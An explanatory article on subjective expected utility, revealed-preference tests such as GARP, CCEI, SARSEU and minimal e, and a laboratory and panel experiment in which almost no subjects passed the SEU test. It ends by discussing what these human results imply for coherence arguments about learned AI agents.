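# Do human violations of subjective expected utility show that learned AI agents fail a coherence test?

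## What does it mean to say that an agent maximises expected utility?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. According to the theory, an agent should put a value on each possible result of an option, weight each value by how likely the result is, add up the weighted values, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers mostly discuss it as an account of how people ought to choose. Economists use it to model how people do choose, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict how very capable machines will choose.

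In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) asked students and members of a US survey panel to divide a budget between bets on uncertain events. Most chose as though some fixed utility function ranked their options, but hardly anyone chose as expected utility theory predicts. According to coherence arguments, capable AI agents will behave as expected-utility maximisers, because any other agent will sometimes take an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have had. People are capable agents too, so their choices seem to count against this prediction. Whether they do depends on which kind of utility maximisation people fail at, since "maximising utility" can mean several quite different things.

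### States, acts and outcomes

A state is one way the world may turn out, and the agent has no control over it. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act assigns an outcome to every state. A portfolio of assets, for example, is an act because it gives a payoff in each state. Outcomes need not be money. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known form in his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and he used the example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes breaking the egg as the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

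A bet with two states shows the arithmetic. Suppose the only uncertainty is tomorrow's weather, and an agent can have one of these for free:

| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | $16 | $0 |
| Safe payment | $4 | $4 |

Suppose the agent thinks rain is 40% likely and the utility it assigns to a sum of money is the square root of the number of dollars. The bet pays $16 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6. The safe payment of $4 has a utility of 2, so the agent takes it, even though the bet pays $6.40 on average. The agent is risk-averse because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If a new forecast raises its probability of rain above 50%, it switches to the bet.

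### From any utility function to expected utility

An agent can also be said to "maximise utility" under much weaker assumptions. In this general sense, an agent maximises utility if, from every set of available options, it chooses the one that a single fixed utility function ranks highest. The function may have any form. It assigns numbers to whole acts, and only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A). An agent that looks only at the worst payoff of each act meets both conditions. It takes the safe $4 whatever the forecast, and probability plays no part in its choices.

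For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness follows almost automatically, because a chooser has to choose something. They still have to check that the choices never form a cycle, and the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) states that condition exactly for purchases from a budget.

Probabilistic sophistication, introduced by the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler (1992), is a stricter hypothesis. The agent assigns one probability to each state and judges an act only by the resulting probability distribution over payoffs. If it thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, then "$16 if it rains" and "$16 if it stays dry" are the same lottery to it, and it must be indifferent between them. The hypothesis places few limits on how the agent ranks different lotteries, and the agent need not rank them by expected utility or any other average.

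Subjective expected utility (SEU) is the strictest of these hypotheses. The agent chooses as if it had a single probability P for each state and one utility function u over outcomes, and maximised the probability-weighted average. For an act f and states s₁, s₂ and so on, that average is

U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

The probabilities are "subjective" because they are the agent's own; nobody has to announce them or agree with them.

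Savage derived probabilities from preferences between acts instead of assuming that agents have them. He showed that if the preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, a matching P and u must exist. P is unique, and u is fixed apart from its zero point and unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The derivation works because bets reveal beliefs. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain more likely. This inference requires that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that the size of the prize not change which event the agent prefers to bet on. Savage included both conditions as axioms. His theorem also needs preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, which no real record of choices comes close to covering. Some of these assignments are acts that nobody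 could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll even when there is no rain.

### The sure-thing principle, and two ways to break it

The sure-thing principle is the most disputed of Savage's axioms. Under this principle, if two acts give the same outcome in some event, replacing that outcome with another shared outcome should not change which act the agent prefers.

The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people's preferences switch when the only thing that changes is a payoff both options share. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version uses a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people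 take the certain $2,400 the first time and the chance of $2,500 the second time. Someone who chooses this way can accept that every ticket has a one in a hundred chance and still be probabilistically sophisticated, but they do not choose by averaging utilities.

Daniel Ellsberg's case does deeper damage. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportion. One ball comes out, and there are four possible bets on its colour:

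| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C. A and B pay the same on yellow, and C and D are the same two bets with a different payoff on yellow, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. It also fits no single set of probabilities. Preferring A to B means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring D to C means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and since both include yellow, this implies that black is more likely than red. Risk aversion cannot explain the pattern, because every bet pays either the same prize or nothing. The derivation assumes only that people prefer the bet they consider more likely to win. It does not use the averaging formula, so the pattern violates probabilistic sophistication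 as well as SEU.

This pattern is usually called ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. A minority choose B and C instead, which also violates the principle. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly rather than careless, and found it in reasonable people who "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's axioms. He gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical bets to fellow theorists and letting them reconsider. Some changed their minds. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms and kept those choices anyway.

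*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices like these can still maximise a utility function, by turning the urn into a shopping problem. Each of three assets pays out in one state. State 2 has a known probability of one third, and states 1 and 3 share the other two thirds in unknown proportion. Suppose the assets cost 1, 2 and 3 per unit, and a buyer chooses 2, 3 and 1 units of them. Then the prices of the first and third assets are swapped, and the buyer swaps those quantities too. Both times the buyer holds most of the asset with known odds, although one of the others is cheaper. With a single set of probabilities, the first choice makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below one third, and the second only if state 3 does. Both cannot be true, since the two probabilities must add up to two thirds. But the choices don't form a cycle, because each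 portfolio cost 11 when the buyer chose it and the other would have cost 13, so the buyer never turned down one for the other.

Maxmin expected utility (MEU), which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, is the best-known attempt to account for such people's choices. It replaces the single probability with a set of candidate probabilities. The agent works out an act's expected utility under each candidate and judges the act by the lowest. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If $100 is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the worst-case values of A, B, C and D are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent picks A over B and D over C, as most people do. When the set has only one member, MEU is the same as SEU.

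MEU therefore does not belong on the ladder between probabilistic sophistication and SEU. It is a branch off to the side, as the two paradoxes make plain:

| Hypothesis | What the agent needs | Can it fit Allais's pattern? | Can it fit Ellsberg's pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | A consistent ranking of acts | Yes | Yes |
| Probabilistic sophistication | One probability per state | Yes | No |
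| MEU | A set of probabilities and a utility function | No, if the agent accepts the ticket odds | Yes |
| SEU | One probability per state and a utility function | No | No |

Knowing that a person violates SEU tells us little about how they choose. They may have no stable ranking of options, have a ranking but no definite probabilities, or have both but rank options by something other than their probability-weighted average utility.

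### Representing, computing and ought

People also confuse three claims about an agent and its utility function. One is that the function represents the agent's choices, meaning that the agent chooses as a maximiser of that function would. This claim describes a pattern in behaviour, so an insurance clerk who looks up every decision in a printed table satisfies it if the entries happen to match that maximiser's choices, even if the clerk has never heard of utility.

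The claim that an agent computes expected utility goes further, because it concerns the agent's internal process, and Savage's theorem does not establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the theorem's probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's real beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. The entry still favours reading the probabilities and utilities as real beliefs and desires, as the best explanation of the preferences. Buchak uses "psychological realism" for the view that utility corresponds to something in the mind, and "formalism" for the view that it is only a convenient way to write preferences down. Computing expected utility also doesn't guarantee choices that fit a utility function, since a program that explicitly multiplies probabilities by utilities may estimate them with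 too much noise.

Another claim is that an agent ought to maximise expected utility. People's failure to do so does not refute this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats it as long established that typical individuals do not conform to the theory, then asks whether they should. *Decision making under uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019), which summarises their experiment for a pensions institute, reports that many economists accept SEU as the correct advice to give. Ellsberg thought it bad advice for at least some people facing ambiguous odds. An experiment on choices cannot settle that dispute, but it can directly test whether those choices can be represented as maximising expected utility.

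### What the human failures might mean for AI

The AI systems at issue here are learned agents, such as language models or policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Their choices come from training, and nobody wrote a utility function into them that an engineer could look up. This gives people a reason to argue from humans, the one kind of capable agent with a long experimental record, and they can do so in at least three ways.

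The simplest argument is by analogy. People fail SEU, so AI agents probably fail it too. The strength of this argument depends on whether AI agents share the causes of people's failures. A system that learned from human writing might well pick up a dislike of unknown odds. The subjects of Echenique and colleagues made their choices by moving a slider on a screen, and the system presumably would not pick up any boredom with that task.

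People can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that all capable agents behave as expected-utility maximisers, since they are capable and still fail the coherence test. We can't infer from this how any particular AI system will choose, and someone could accept the argument while expecting most future systems to pass. The argument is much weaker against a claim about agents far more capable than people, or about choices where failing would leave the agent much worse off.

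One could also give the same experiment to AI systems, on the view that the test people fail is the right test for AI. Whether it is depends on whether dividing money between uncertain events measures, in a machine, the property that the coherence arguments are about. The human pass rate hardly matters here. A system might fail because it has no use for money, or pass because it was trained on enough finance textbooks, and neither result would show how it pursues the things it was trained to pursue.

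## How can a record of choices be tested for expected-utility maximisation?

No real record of choices is complete enough for Savage's theorem, so economists ask only whether the recorded choices could have come from an agent that maximises expected utility. This question has an exact answer when the choices are purchases from a budget.

### Choices from a budget

In each round of such an experiment, the agent gets a budget of tokens to spend on assets, one for each state. A unit of an asset pays $1 if its state occurs and nothing otherwise. The researcher records the prices and the portfolio the agent buys, then changes the prices and repeats, without asking the agent about probabilities or utilities.

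An example with two rounds is enough to show how the tests work. Suppose the uncertain event is whether it rains on Saturday, and the agent learns nothing new about the weather between Monday and Tuesday.

| Day | Prices (rain, dry) | Units bought (rain, dry) | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 |
| Tuesday | (1, 1) | (3, 5) | 8 |

On Tuesday the agent could have bought Monday's portfolio, (4, 1), for 5 tokens and had 3 left. It bought (3, 5) instead, so economists say it "revealed" a preference for (3, 5) over (4, 1). Monday's purchase reveals no preference between them, because (3, 5) would have cost 11 tokens and the agent had only 9.

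Revealed preferences can also form chains. If an agent bought A when it could afford B, and bought B when it could afford C, it has revealed a preference for A over C. GARP forbids the agent from completing a cycle by buying C when A would have cost less than the agent spent. The two-day record contains only one comparison, so it has no cycle and satisfies GARP.

Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, is that a record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and strictly increasing utility function explains every choice in it. The function must be strictly increasing, meaning that the agent prefers more to less, because an agent that was indifferent between all portfolios could buy anything. As Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, the "if and only if" means that once a record passes, no other test of the same choices could show that the agent was not maximising some utility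 function.

The proof also gives a recipe for building the function. It requires a utility level for each round and a value for an extra token in that round, which together must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For the two-day record, utility levels of 0 and 3 and token values of 2 and 1 will do. They give

U(r, d) = the smaller of 4r + 2d − 18 and r + d − 5,

where r and d are the dollars the agent receives if it rains and if it stays dry. Monday's portfolio scores 0, and nothing else the agent could afford on Monday scores more. Tuesday's scores 3, and the same is true of it. So the agent maximises utility on both days, although nothing in the formula looks like a probability.

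### Measuring how badly a record fails

Long records nearly always contain a few inconsistent choices, so researchers usually report the CCEI alongside the pass or fail. To calculate it, they count a portfolio as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. Lowering e removes comparisons between portfolios, until no cycles remain. The CCEI is the highest e that leaves no cycles, or more exactly the least upper bound of such values. The two-day record has no cycles even when e is 1, so its CCEI is 1.

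*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of a record that becomes consistent only when we shrink the budgets. In the example, scaled up tenfold here, an agent with 10 tokens buys (4, 8) at prices of 0.5 and 1, and (10, 0) at prices of 1 and 0.5. The agent could have bought (10, 0) for 5 tokens when it chose (4, 8), and (4, 8) for 8 tokens when it chose (10, 0), so its choices reveal a preference for each portfolio over the other. This cycle disappears only when we shrink the budgets below 80% of their original size, so the CCEI is 0.8.

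Researchers often describe an agent like this as wasting 20% of its money, and Dembo and colleagues similarly write of the fraction of the budget left "on the table". Echenique doubts that this makes sense. An agent wastes money if it could have got the same thing for less. Here "the same thing" can't mean the same utility, because no utility function fits the choices. If it means the same two portfolios, the agent could have bought each at the prices that made it cheaper and paid 13 tokens in total instead of 20, saving 35% rather than 20%.

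Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful version of the money reading. If the CCEI is 0.8, then under any well-behaved utility function there is at least one round in which the agent could have reached the same utility for almost 20% less. There is also some function under which it could never have saved much more than 20% in any round. Echenique accepts this statement and recommends that other researchers adopt it. It is much weaker than "the agent wastes a fifth of its income", because it may concern only one round and doesn't identify any function as the agent's own.

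Echenique's complaint about ranking people by their CCEI is harder to answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Alice seems much more consistent, but at the prices in Echenique's example both have a CCEI of 0.8. The index depends on how severe the worst cycle is, and Alice's one lapse is as severe as any of Bob's. A high CCEI is good evidence that some utility function nearly fits a record, but small differences between people's scores don't show who is more rational.

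### What expected utility adds

The two-day record has a CCEI of 1, which is perfect consistency by this measure, even though the agent isn't maximising expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, explain why the CCEI misses such failures. Shrinking a budget moves the budget line inwards without changing its slope, which is the rate at which the agent can trade money in one state for money in another. But expected utility constrains how the agent responds to that slope.

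An agent that maximises SEU will keep moving tokens between assets until the last token spent on each adds the same expected utility. Write u′(x) for the extra utility of another dollar when the agent already has x dollars in that state. Then in every round, for every state s,

P(s) × u′(payoff in s) = λ × price of s,

where λ is the value of an extra token in that round. Economists call these equations first-order conditions. Dividing the equation for rain by the equation for dry weather removes λ:

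[P(rain) / P(dry)] × [u′(rain payoff) / u′(dry payoff)] = rain price / dry price.

On Monday the right-hand side is 2, and the payoffs are $4 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. If the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral, an extra dollar adds no more utility at $4 than at $1, so the ratio of the two u′ terms is at most 1. The ratio of probabilities must then be at least 2. On Tuesday the right-hand side is 1 and the agent holds more of the dry asset, so by the same reasoning the ratio of probabilities is at most 1. No single set of probabilities fits both days, because the agent bought as if rain were at least twice as likely as dry weather on Monday and no more likely than dry weather on Tuesday.

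These choices don't fit MEU either, even though it allows the agent a set of candidate probabilities. An MEU agent would judge Monday's portfolio, which pays more in the rain, by the candidate that makes rain least likely, and Tuesday's by the candidate that makes rain most likely. The lowest ratio in its set would therefore have to be at least 2 and the highest at most 1, which is impossible.

In a longer record the conflict may involve many rounds at once, and comparing two of them won't find it. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a general condition, SARSEU, in 2015. Take any list of pairs of payoffs from the record (the same payoff may appear more than once) such that:

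1. in each pair, the payoff on the left is larger than the payoff on the right;
2. each state appears on the left as often as on the right;
3. each round appears on the left as often as on the right.

Each pair gives a ratio, the price attached to the left-hand payoff divided by the price attached to the right-hand one. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every such list.

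The two-day record fails the test because of two pairs: (4, 1) from Monday and (5, 3) from Tuesday. The 4 and the 3 are for rain, and the 5 and the 1 are for dry weather, so each kind of weather and each day appears once on the left and once on the right. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, and their product is 2.

The first-order conditions explain why a risk-averse SEU agent could never produce this. Each price equals P × u′ / λ. Because the states balance, the probabilities cancel, and because the rounds balance, the λs cancel too. All that remains is u′(4)/u′(1) × u′(5)/u′(3), and neither factor can exceed 1 if extra dollars are worth less and less. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) calls these lists "doubly balanced" and interprets the axiom as a form of downward-sloping demand: the agent buys less of what costs more, once we have allowed for its beliefs and its budgets.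 Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, which is much harder. If a record satisfies SARSEU, there are probabilities and a concave utility function that explain it. (Here "concave" means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last.)

### Turning the test into a linear programme

Looking for numbers that solve the first-order conditions is an easier way to check SARSEU than listing every possible sequence of pairs. The unknowns are a probability P for each state, a λ for each round and a marginal utility v for each payoff. They must all be positive and satisfy P × v = λ × price for every state in every round, and a larger payoff must never have a larger v than a smaller one.

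These equations multiply unknowns together, which makes them awkward to solve. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log P + log v = log λ + log price.

The prices are known, so this is a set of linear equations, and the condition on the vs becomes a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, will either find a solution or show that none exists. Echenique and colleagues tested their experimental subjects this way.

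With only two days, we can check the equations by hand. Let q be the logarithm of P(rain)/P(dry). Monday's equations give q = log 2 + log v(1) − log v(4), which is at least log 2 because v(1) is at least as large as v(4). Tuesday's give q = log v(5) − log v(3), which is at most 0. No q can satisfy both, so the equations have no solution.

### Minimal e

The linear programme shows only whether a record passes. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* introduces minimal e to measure how far a failing record is from passing. The measure allows for the agent misreading the relative prices by a factor that can differ between rounds. If the factor were the same in every round, different probabilities would explain the choices equally well, so only variation in the factor matters. Minimal e is the smallest e for which the record fits risk-averse SEU when the factors in any two rounds differ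 by a ratio of at most 1 + e.

In the two-day record, the relative price of the rain asset was 2 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. For the choices to fit, the agent must have perceived Monday's relative price as no higher than Tuesday's. It could have halved Monday's, doubled Tuesday's, or read both as about 1.4, but the two misreadings must differ by a factor of at least 2. A factor of 2 is enough, because an agent that saw a relative price of 1 on both days, was risk-neutral and thought rain and dry weather equally likely would not care which portfolio it bought. So 1 + e = 2, and minimal e is 1.

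Echenique and colleagues prove that e is the same whether we assume that the agent misread the prices, that its probabilities varied between rounds, or that its utility in each state varied. In the two-day record, the agent might have read the prices correctly but thought rain twice as likely as dry weather on Monday and only equally likely on Tuesday.

Minimal e depends on the worst conflict in the record, so one careless choice can raise it a lot. Andrews points out that it also uses only the order of the payoffs and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Suppose an extremely risk-averse agent wants the same payoff whatever the weather. It should buy (3, 3) on Monday and (4, 4) on Tuesday. If it makes small errors and buys (3.01, 2.98) and (3.99, 4.01), its minimal e is 1, the same as for the agent that bought (4, 1) and (3, 5). Andrews, who wants an index for training and evaluating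 AI models, proposes one that changes smoothly with the size of the payoffs.

It is also hard to say how large minimal e must be to matter. Echenique and colleagues suggest a statistical threshold for the version of the measure with known probabilities. They suppose that the agent perceives prices with slight noise, and they reject expected utility only if minimal e is larger than such noise would produce. The verdict then depends heavily on how much noise one allows.

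### Dropping risk aversion

The argument that the ratio of probabilities must be at least 2 on Monday and at most 1 on Tuesday assumes concave utility, as do SARSEU and minimal e. Savage's theory doesn't require concavity, so an expected-utility maximiser with non-concave utility can fail these tests.

Someone can maximise expected utility and still fail a test that assumes risk aversion. Suppose a person needs $10 for a train ticket, has little use for any other sum, and thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. They have 20 tokens, and each dollar costs 2 tokens if it is to be paid out in rain and 1 if it is to be paid out in dry weather. They can't afford $10 in both states, so they buy $10 for rain, the likelier one. With 10 tokens and prices of 1.5 and 1, they can't afford $10 for rain, so they buy $10 for dry weather. Both choices maximise expected utility. But an analyst who assumed risk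 aversion would infer from the first choice that the person thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and from the second that they think it is at most 1.5 times as likely. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the person doesn't maximise expected utility.

Echenique and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that expected-utility maximisers who seek risk would put everything into one asset, as the traveller does. About 76% of the participants in the three large experiments they reanalysed never did so. This makes the assumption reasonable for most people dividing small sums of money, but gives us no particular reason to apply it to other kinds of agent.

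Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published a test in 2020 that does not require the utility function to be concave. They list the payoffs in the record, add zero, and form a grid of every portfolio that can be made from those amounts. In the two-day record the amounts are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 25 portfolios. They then check whether there are probabilities, and a utility for each amount that rises with the amount, that make each of the agent's purchases at least as good as every portfolio on the grid that it could afford, and better than any that would have left it with unspent tokens. If there are, then a full utility function that fits the record also exists.

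The two-day record also fails this test. On Monday the agent could have bought (1, 4), its actual portfolio with the payoffs swapped, for 6 tokens and had 3 left over. Choosing (4, 1) instead makes sense only if it considers rain more likely than dry weather. On Tuesday it could have swapped (3, 5) for (5, 3) at no cost, and declining makes sense only if it does not consider rain more likely. These choices therefore violate SEU whatever the agent's attitude to risk, whereas the traveller's choices pass the test.

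This method is hard to compute when the probabilities are unknown. The problem is linear if only the utilities are unknown, but otherwise each comparison adds up several products of an unknown probability and an unknown utility, and taking logarithms no longer makes the problem linear. Echenique and colleagues cite this as the method's drawback for testing SEU, and assume risk aversion instead. Dembo and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that subjects treat all three states in their experiment as equally likely, and report that allowing other probabilities made little difference.

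Dembo and colleagues also shrink the budgets, as for the CCEI, until the choices fit each hypothesis in turn. This gives every person one score for having some utility function, a second for probabilistic sophistication and a third for expected utility, each no higher than the one before. The gaps between a person's scores indicate which assumption fails. Someone whose score falls only at the last step has stable preferences and definite probabilities, but doesn't average utilities.

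### A test for probabilistic sophistication

The swapping argument is an instance of a condition that the economist Larry Epstein published in 2000. Suppose an agent buys more of asset A than of asset B in one round, although A costs at least as much. In another round it buys more of B than of A, although B costs at least as much. If the prices differ in at least one of these rounds, the agent is not probabilistically sophisticated. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the states, in one of the two rounds it could have had a better chance of the larger payoff, or the same chance for less money.

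The two-day agent bought more of the rain asset when it cost twice as much as the dry asset, and more of the dry asset when the prices were equal. These choices are consistent with maximising some utility function, but they rule out the stronger hypotheses, including subjective expected utility.

Epstein's condition is necessary but not sufficient for probabilistic sophistication, so a record that satisfies it might still come from an agent with no definite probabilities.

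### How often would a random chooser pass?

Passing the test is strong evidence only if the agent could easily have failed. Suppose the agent had had 20 tokens on Monday instead of 9. It could then have afforded anything it might buy on Tuesday, while anything that used up Monday's budget would have been too expensive on Tuesday. No pair of choices could have produced a cycle, so any agent would have satisfied GARP. A test's power is its ability to detect agents that don't fit the hypothesis, and it depends on the prices and budgets the researcher chooses.

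A test's power is usually measured by how often random choices would fail it. If we pick a point uniformly at random on each of the original two budget lines, the pair satisfies GARP about 90% of the time and fits risk-averse SEU about 71% of the time. Two rounds can expose a failure, as they did here, but passing them is very weak evidence that the chooser meets either standard.

Echenique and colleagues used 20 budgets, ten for each of two ways of dividing the possible events, and simulated 10,000 random choosers. They also built artificial subjects by drawing, for each budget, one of the choices that real subjects had made on it. These artificial subjects choose as real people do on each budget, but their choices don't come from a single consistent set of preferences.

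| Test | Two-day example, random points | 20 budgets, random points | 20 budgets, shuffled laboratory choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 90% pass | 3% pass | 19–26% pass |
| Epstein's condition | 83% pass | 19% pass | 39–52% pass |
| Risk-averse SEU | 71% pass | 0% pass | 0% pass |

(For the 20 budgets, a pass on Epstein's condition also required the agent not to bet less on an event after the researchers had enlarged it.)

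The same pass rate would therefore mean different things on different tests. If half of a group of real subjects passed on these budgets, that would be well above chance for GARP, but might be no better than shuffled choices for Epstein's condition. For SEU, even a handful of passes would be hard to attribute to chance, but a failure is much less informative, since an agent that maximised expected utility with small errors would probably fail too.

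Random choice is also a useful benchmark for the distance measures. On the 20 budgets, the random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.87 and an average minimal e of 1.71. A subject in this experiment could therefore get a CCEI of 0.87, which may look close to perfect consistency, by picking points on the budget lines at random.

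## What did the laboratory and panel experiment find?

Echenique and colleagues ran these tests on two groups. The first was 127 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who were about 20 years old on average and spent an hour in a laboratory. The second was 764 members of the Understanding America Study, an online panel that researchers use to survey the US population. They were 50 on average and took part on their own devices.

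### The bets

In each round, subjects had 100 tokens to divide between two accounts. Each account paid out only if a certain event happened, and the screen showed how much each token in it would then be worth. In one round, a token was worth 50 cents in an account that paid if a stock rose sharply, and 12 cents in an account that paid if it didn't. A student who put all 100 tokens on the sharp rise would get $50 or nothing, while putting about 19 there and the rest in the other account would guarantee $9.68. The panel faced the same choices with amounts ten times as large.

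Subjects saw a chart of a fictitious stock's price over 300 periods and bet on where the price would be 200 periods later. It could rise by more than a threshold (10% in the instructions' example), fall by more than the threshold, or end up in between. Nobody told them how likely these three states were. Echenique and colleagues picked two charts, one more volatile than the other, and showed each subject one of them. Online workers had not expected the price in either chart to trend clearly up or down. After the stock rounds, the students made another 20 choices about a bag of 30 blue, yellow and red chips in unknown proportions.

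Ten of the 20 rounds were rise questions, where subjects split their tokens between a sharp rise and everything else. The other ten were fall questions, where they split them between a sharp fall and everything else. In the bag rounds, a blue chip replaced the sharp rise and a red chip replaced the sharp fall. An agent that maximises SEU must use the same probabilities and utility function for both kinds of question. If its answers to the rise questions imply that a sharp rise is at least 60% likely, its answers to the fall questions can't imply that a sharp fall is at least 50% likely.

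Before the experiment, a random draw selected the one question that would determine each student's payoff, and its number was placed in a sealed envelope. Students therefore had a reason to treat every question as if it were the only one. They earned about $21 on average, including $7 for turning up. The panel had much weaker incentives. Everyone got $10 for finishing, but only four people received the payoff from one of their choices. Those four got about $138 each, an average of 72 cents across all panel participants.

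About a third of the panel used a phone or tablet, and the small screens made the task hard to follow. Echenique and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the 501 people who used a desktop or laptop computer. They were older and better educated than the people left out (41% had a college degree, against 19%), so the analyzed sample is a little less representative of the US population than the recruited panel.

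### How many people passed

| Test | Students, stock | Students, bag | Panel, stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 58.3% | 66.9% | 44.3% |
| Epstein's condition for probabilistic sophistication | 48.0% | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| SEU | 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| MEU | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Echenique and colleagues report in their abstract that a majority of subjects' choices are consistent with maximising some utility function. This is true of the students in both tasks but not of the panel, where 222 of 501 people passed GARP on both kinds of question. Adding the students' stock rounds to the panel's brings the share who passed to only 47%. A majority of the panel passed only when each kind of question is counted separately, with 66% passing on the rise questions and 60% on the fall questions.

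A pass rate of 44% is still far above chance. Only 3.3% of random choosers passed, and only 10% to 14% of artificial subjects made by shuffling the panel's choices did. Many panel members must therefore have had fairly stable preferences between portfolios.

The evidence for probabilistic sophistication is much weaker. In the panel, 39.5% of people passed Epstein's condition, but so did 27% to 28% of the shuffled subjects. The students passed at rates about ten percentage points higher than their own shuffled choices did. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for probabilistic sophistication, so these figures only weakly support the view that people fail SEU while still assigning a probability to each state.

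Hardly anyone passed the SEU test. No student passed with the stock, and only two passed with the bag. Nine people in the panel passed (seven in an earlier draft). None of the random choosers passed, so these few successes were probably not luck.

However, passing doesn't take great skill. Someone who put 50 tokens in each account in every round, without looking at the token values, would have passed, because an agent with logarithmic utility who thinks the two events in each question are equally likely would make the same choices. Passing therefore doesn't show that a subject worked anything out, and difficult calculations don't explain why people failed, since satisfying SEU didn't require any.

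### Was the SEU test harder because it used more choices?

Echenique and colleagues tested GARP on the ten rise questions and the ten fall questions separately, and counted a subject as passing if both sets passed. For SEU, they required one set of probabilities and one utility function to explain all 20 choices. A subject could therefore pass GARP with one utility function for the rise questions and an incompatible one for the fall questions, but could not pass SEU that way. This makes the comparison between 58% and 0% somewhat biased against SEU.

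The December 2019 draft by Echenique and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because it also gives the SEU pass rates for each kind of question. For the stock rounds they were:

| Choices tested | Pass GARP | Pass SEU |
|---|---|---|
| Students, rise questions | 76.4% | 4.7% |
| Students, fall questions | 68.5% | 1.6% |
| Students, both | 58.3% | 0% |
| Panel, rise questions | 65.9% | 5.4% |
| Panel, fall questions | 59.7% | 4.6% |
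| Panel, both | 44.3% | 1.4% |

With the bag, 7.9% of students passed SEU on the questions about a blue chip and 3.1% on the questions about a red one.

Requiring consistency between the two kinds of question lowers the SEU pass rate, but the rate was already very low without this requirement. On the rise questions, where both tests used the same ten choices, about twelve times as many panel members passed GARP as passed SEU. Most people who failed SEU would have failed even if their answers had not been compared across the two kinds of question.

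### How far from passing were they?

The pass rates don't distinguish someone who made one small mistake from someone who chose at random. The distance measures do, and for GARP they make the human results look better. The students' average CCEI was 0.98 with the stock and 0.99 with the bag, and the median student scored a perfect 1 in both. The panel averaged 0.97. Only 44% of its members passed GARP outright, but half would have passed if their budgets had been less than half a percent smaller. Random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.87.

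Minimal e, which measures distance from SEU, gives a very different result. In the 2021 version of their paper, Echenique and colleagues report an average of 1.61 for the panel and 1.51 for the students, against 1.71 for random choosers. To make the average panel member's choices fit SEU, we would have to suppose that they misread relative prices by a factor up to 2.61 times as large in one round as in another.

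The minimal e in this experiment could not exceed about 3.2, and the average panel member's was roughly half that. The limit exists because any choices could fit SEU if the subject saw the same relative price in every round, as in the two-day example, and the true relative prices within each kind of question differed by a factor of at most about 4.2.

Echenique and colleagues conclude that small mistakes are unlikely to explain the failures. The size of the scores supports this conclusion, but tiny errors can also produce a large minimal e for people who try to avoid risk altogether, as in Andrews's example, and many students chose close to the split that pays the same amount in either event. Scores in the panel also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so many people were much closer to SEU than a typical random chooser and many were further away. People could therefore average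 close to the random score without choosing almost at random, and their high CCEIs show that they didn't choose that way.

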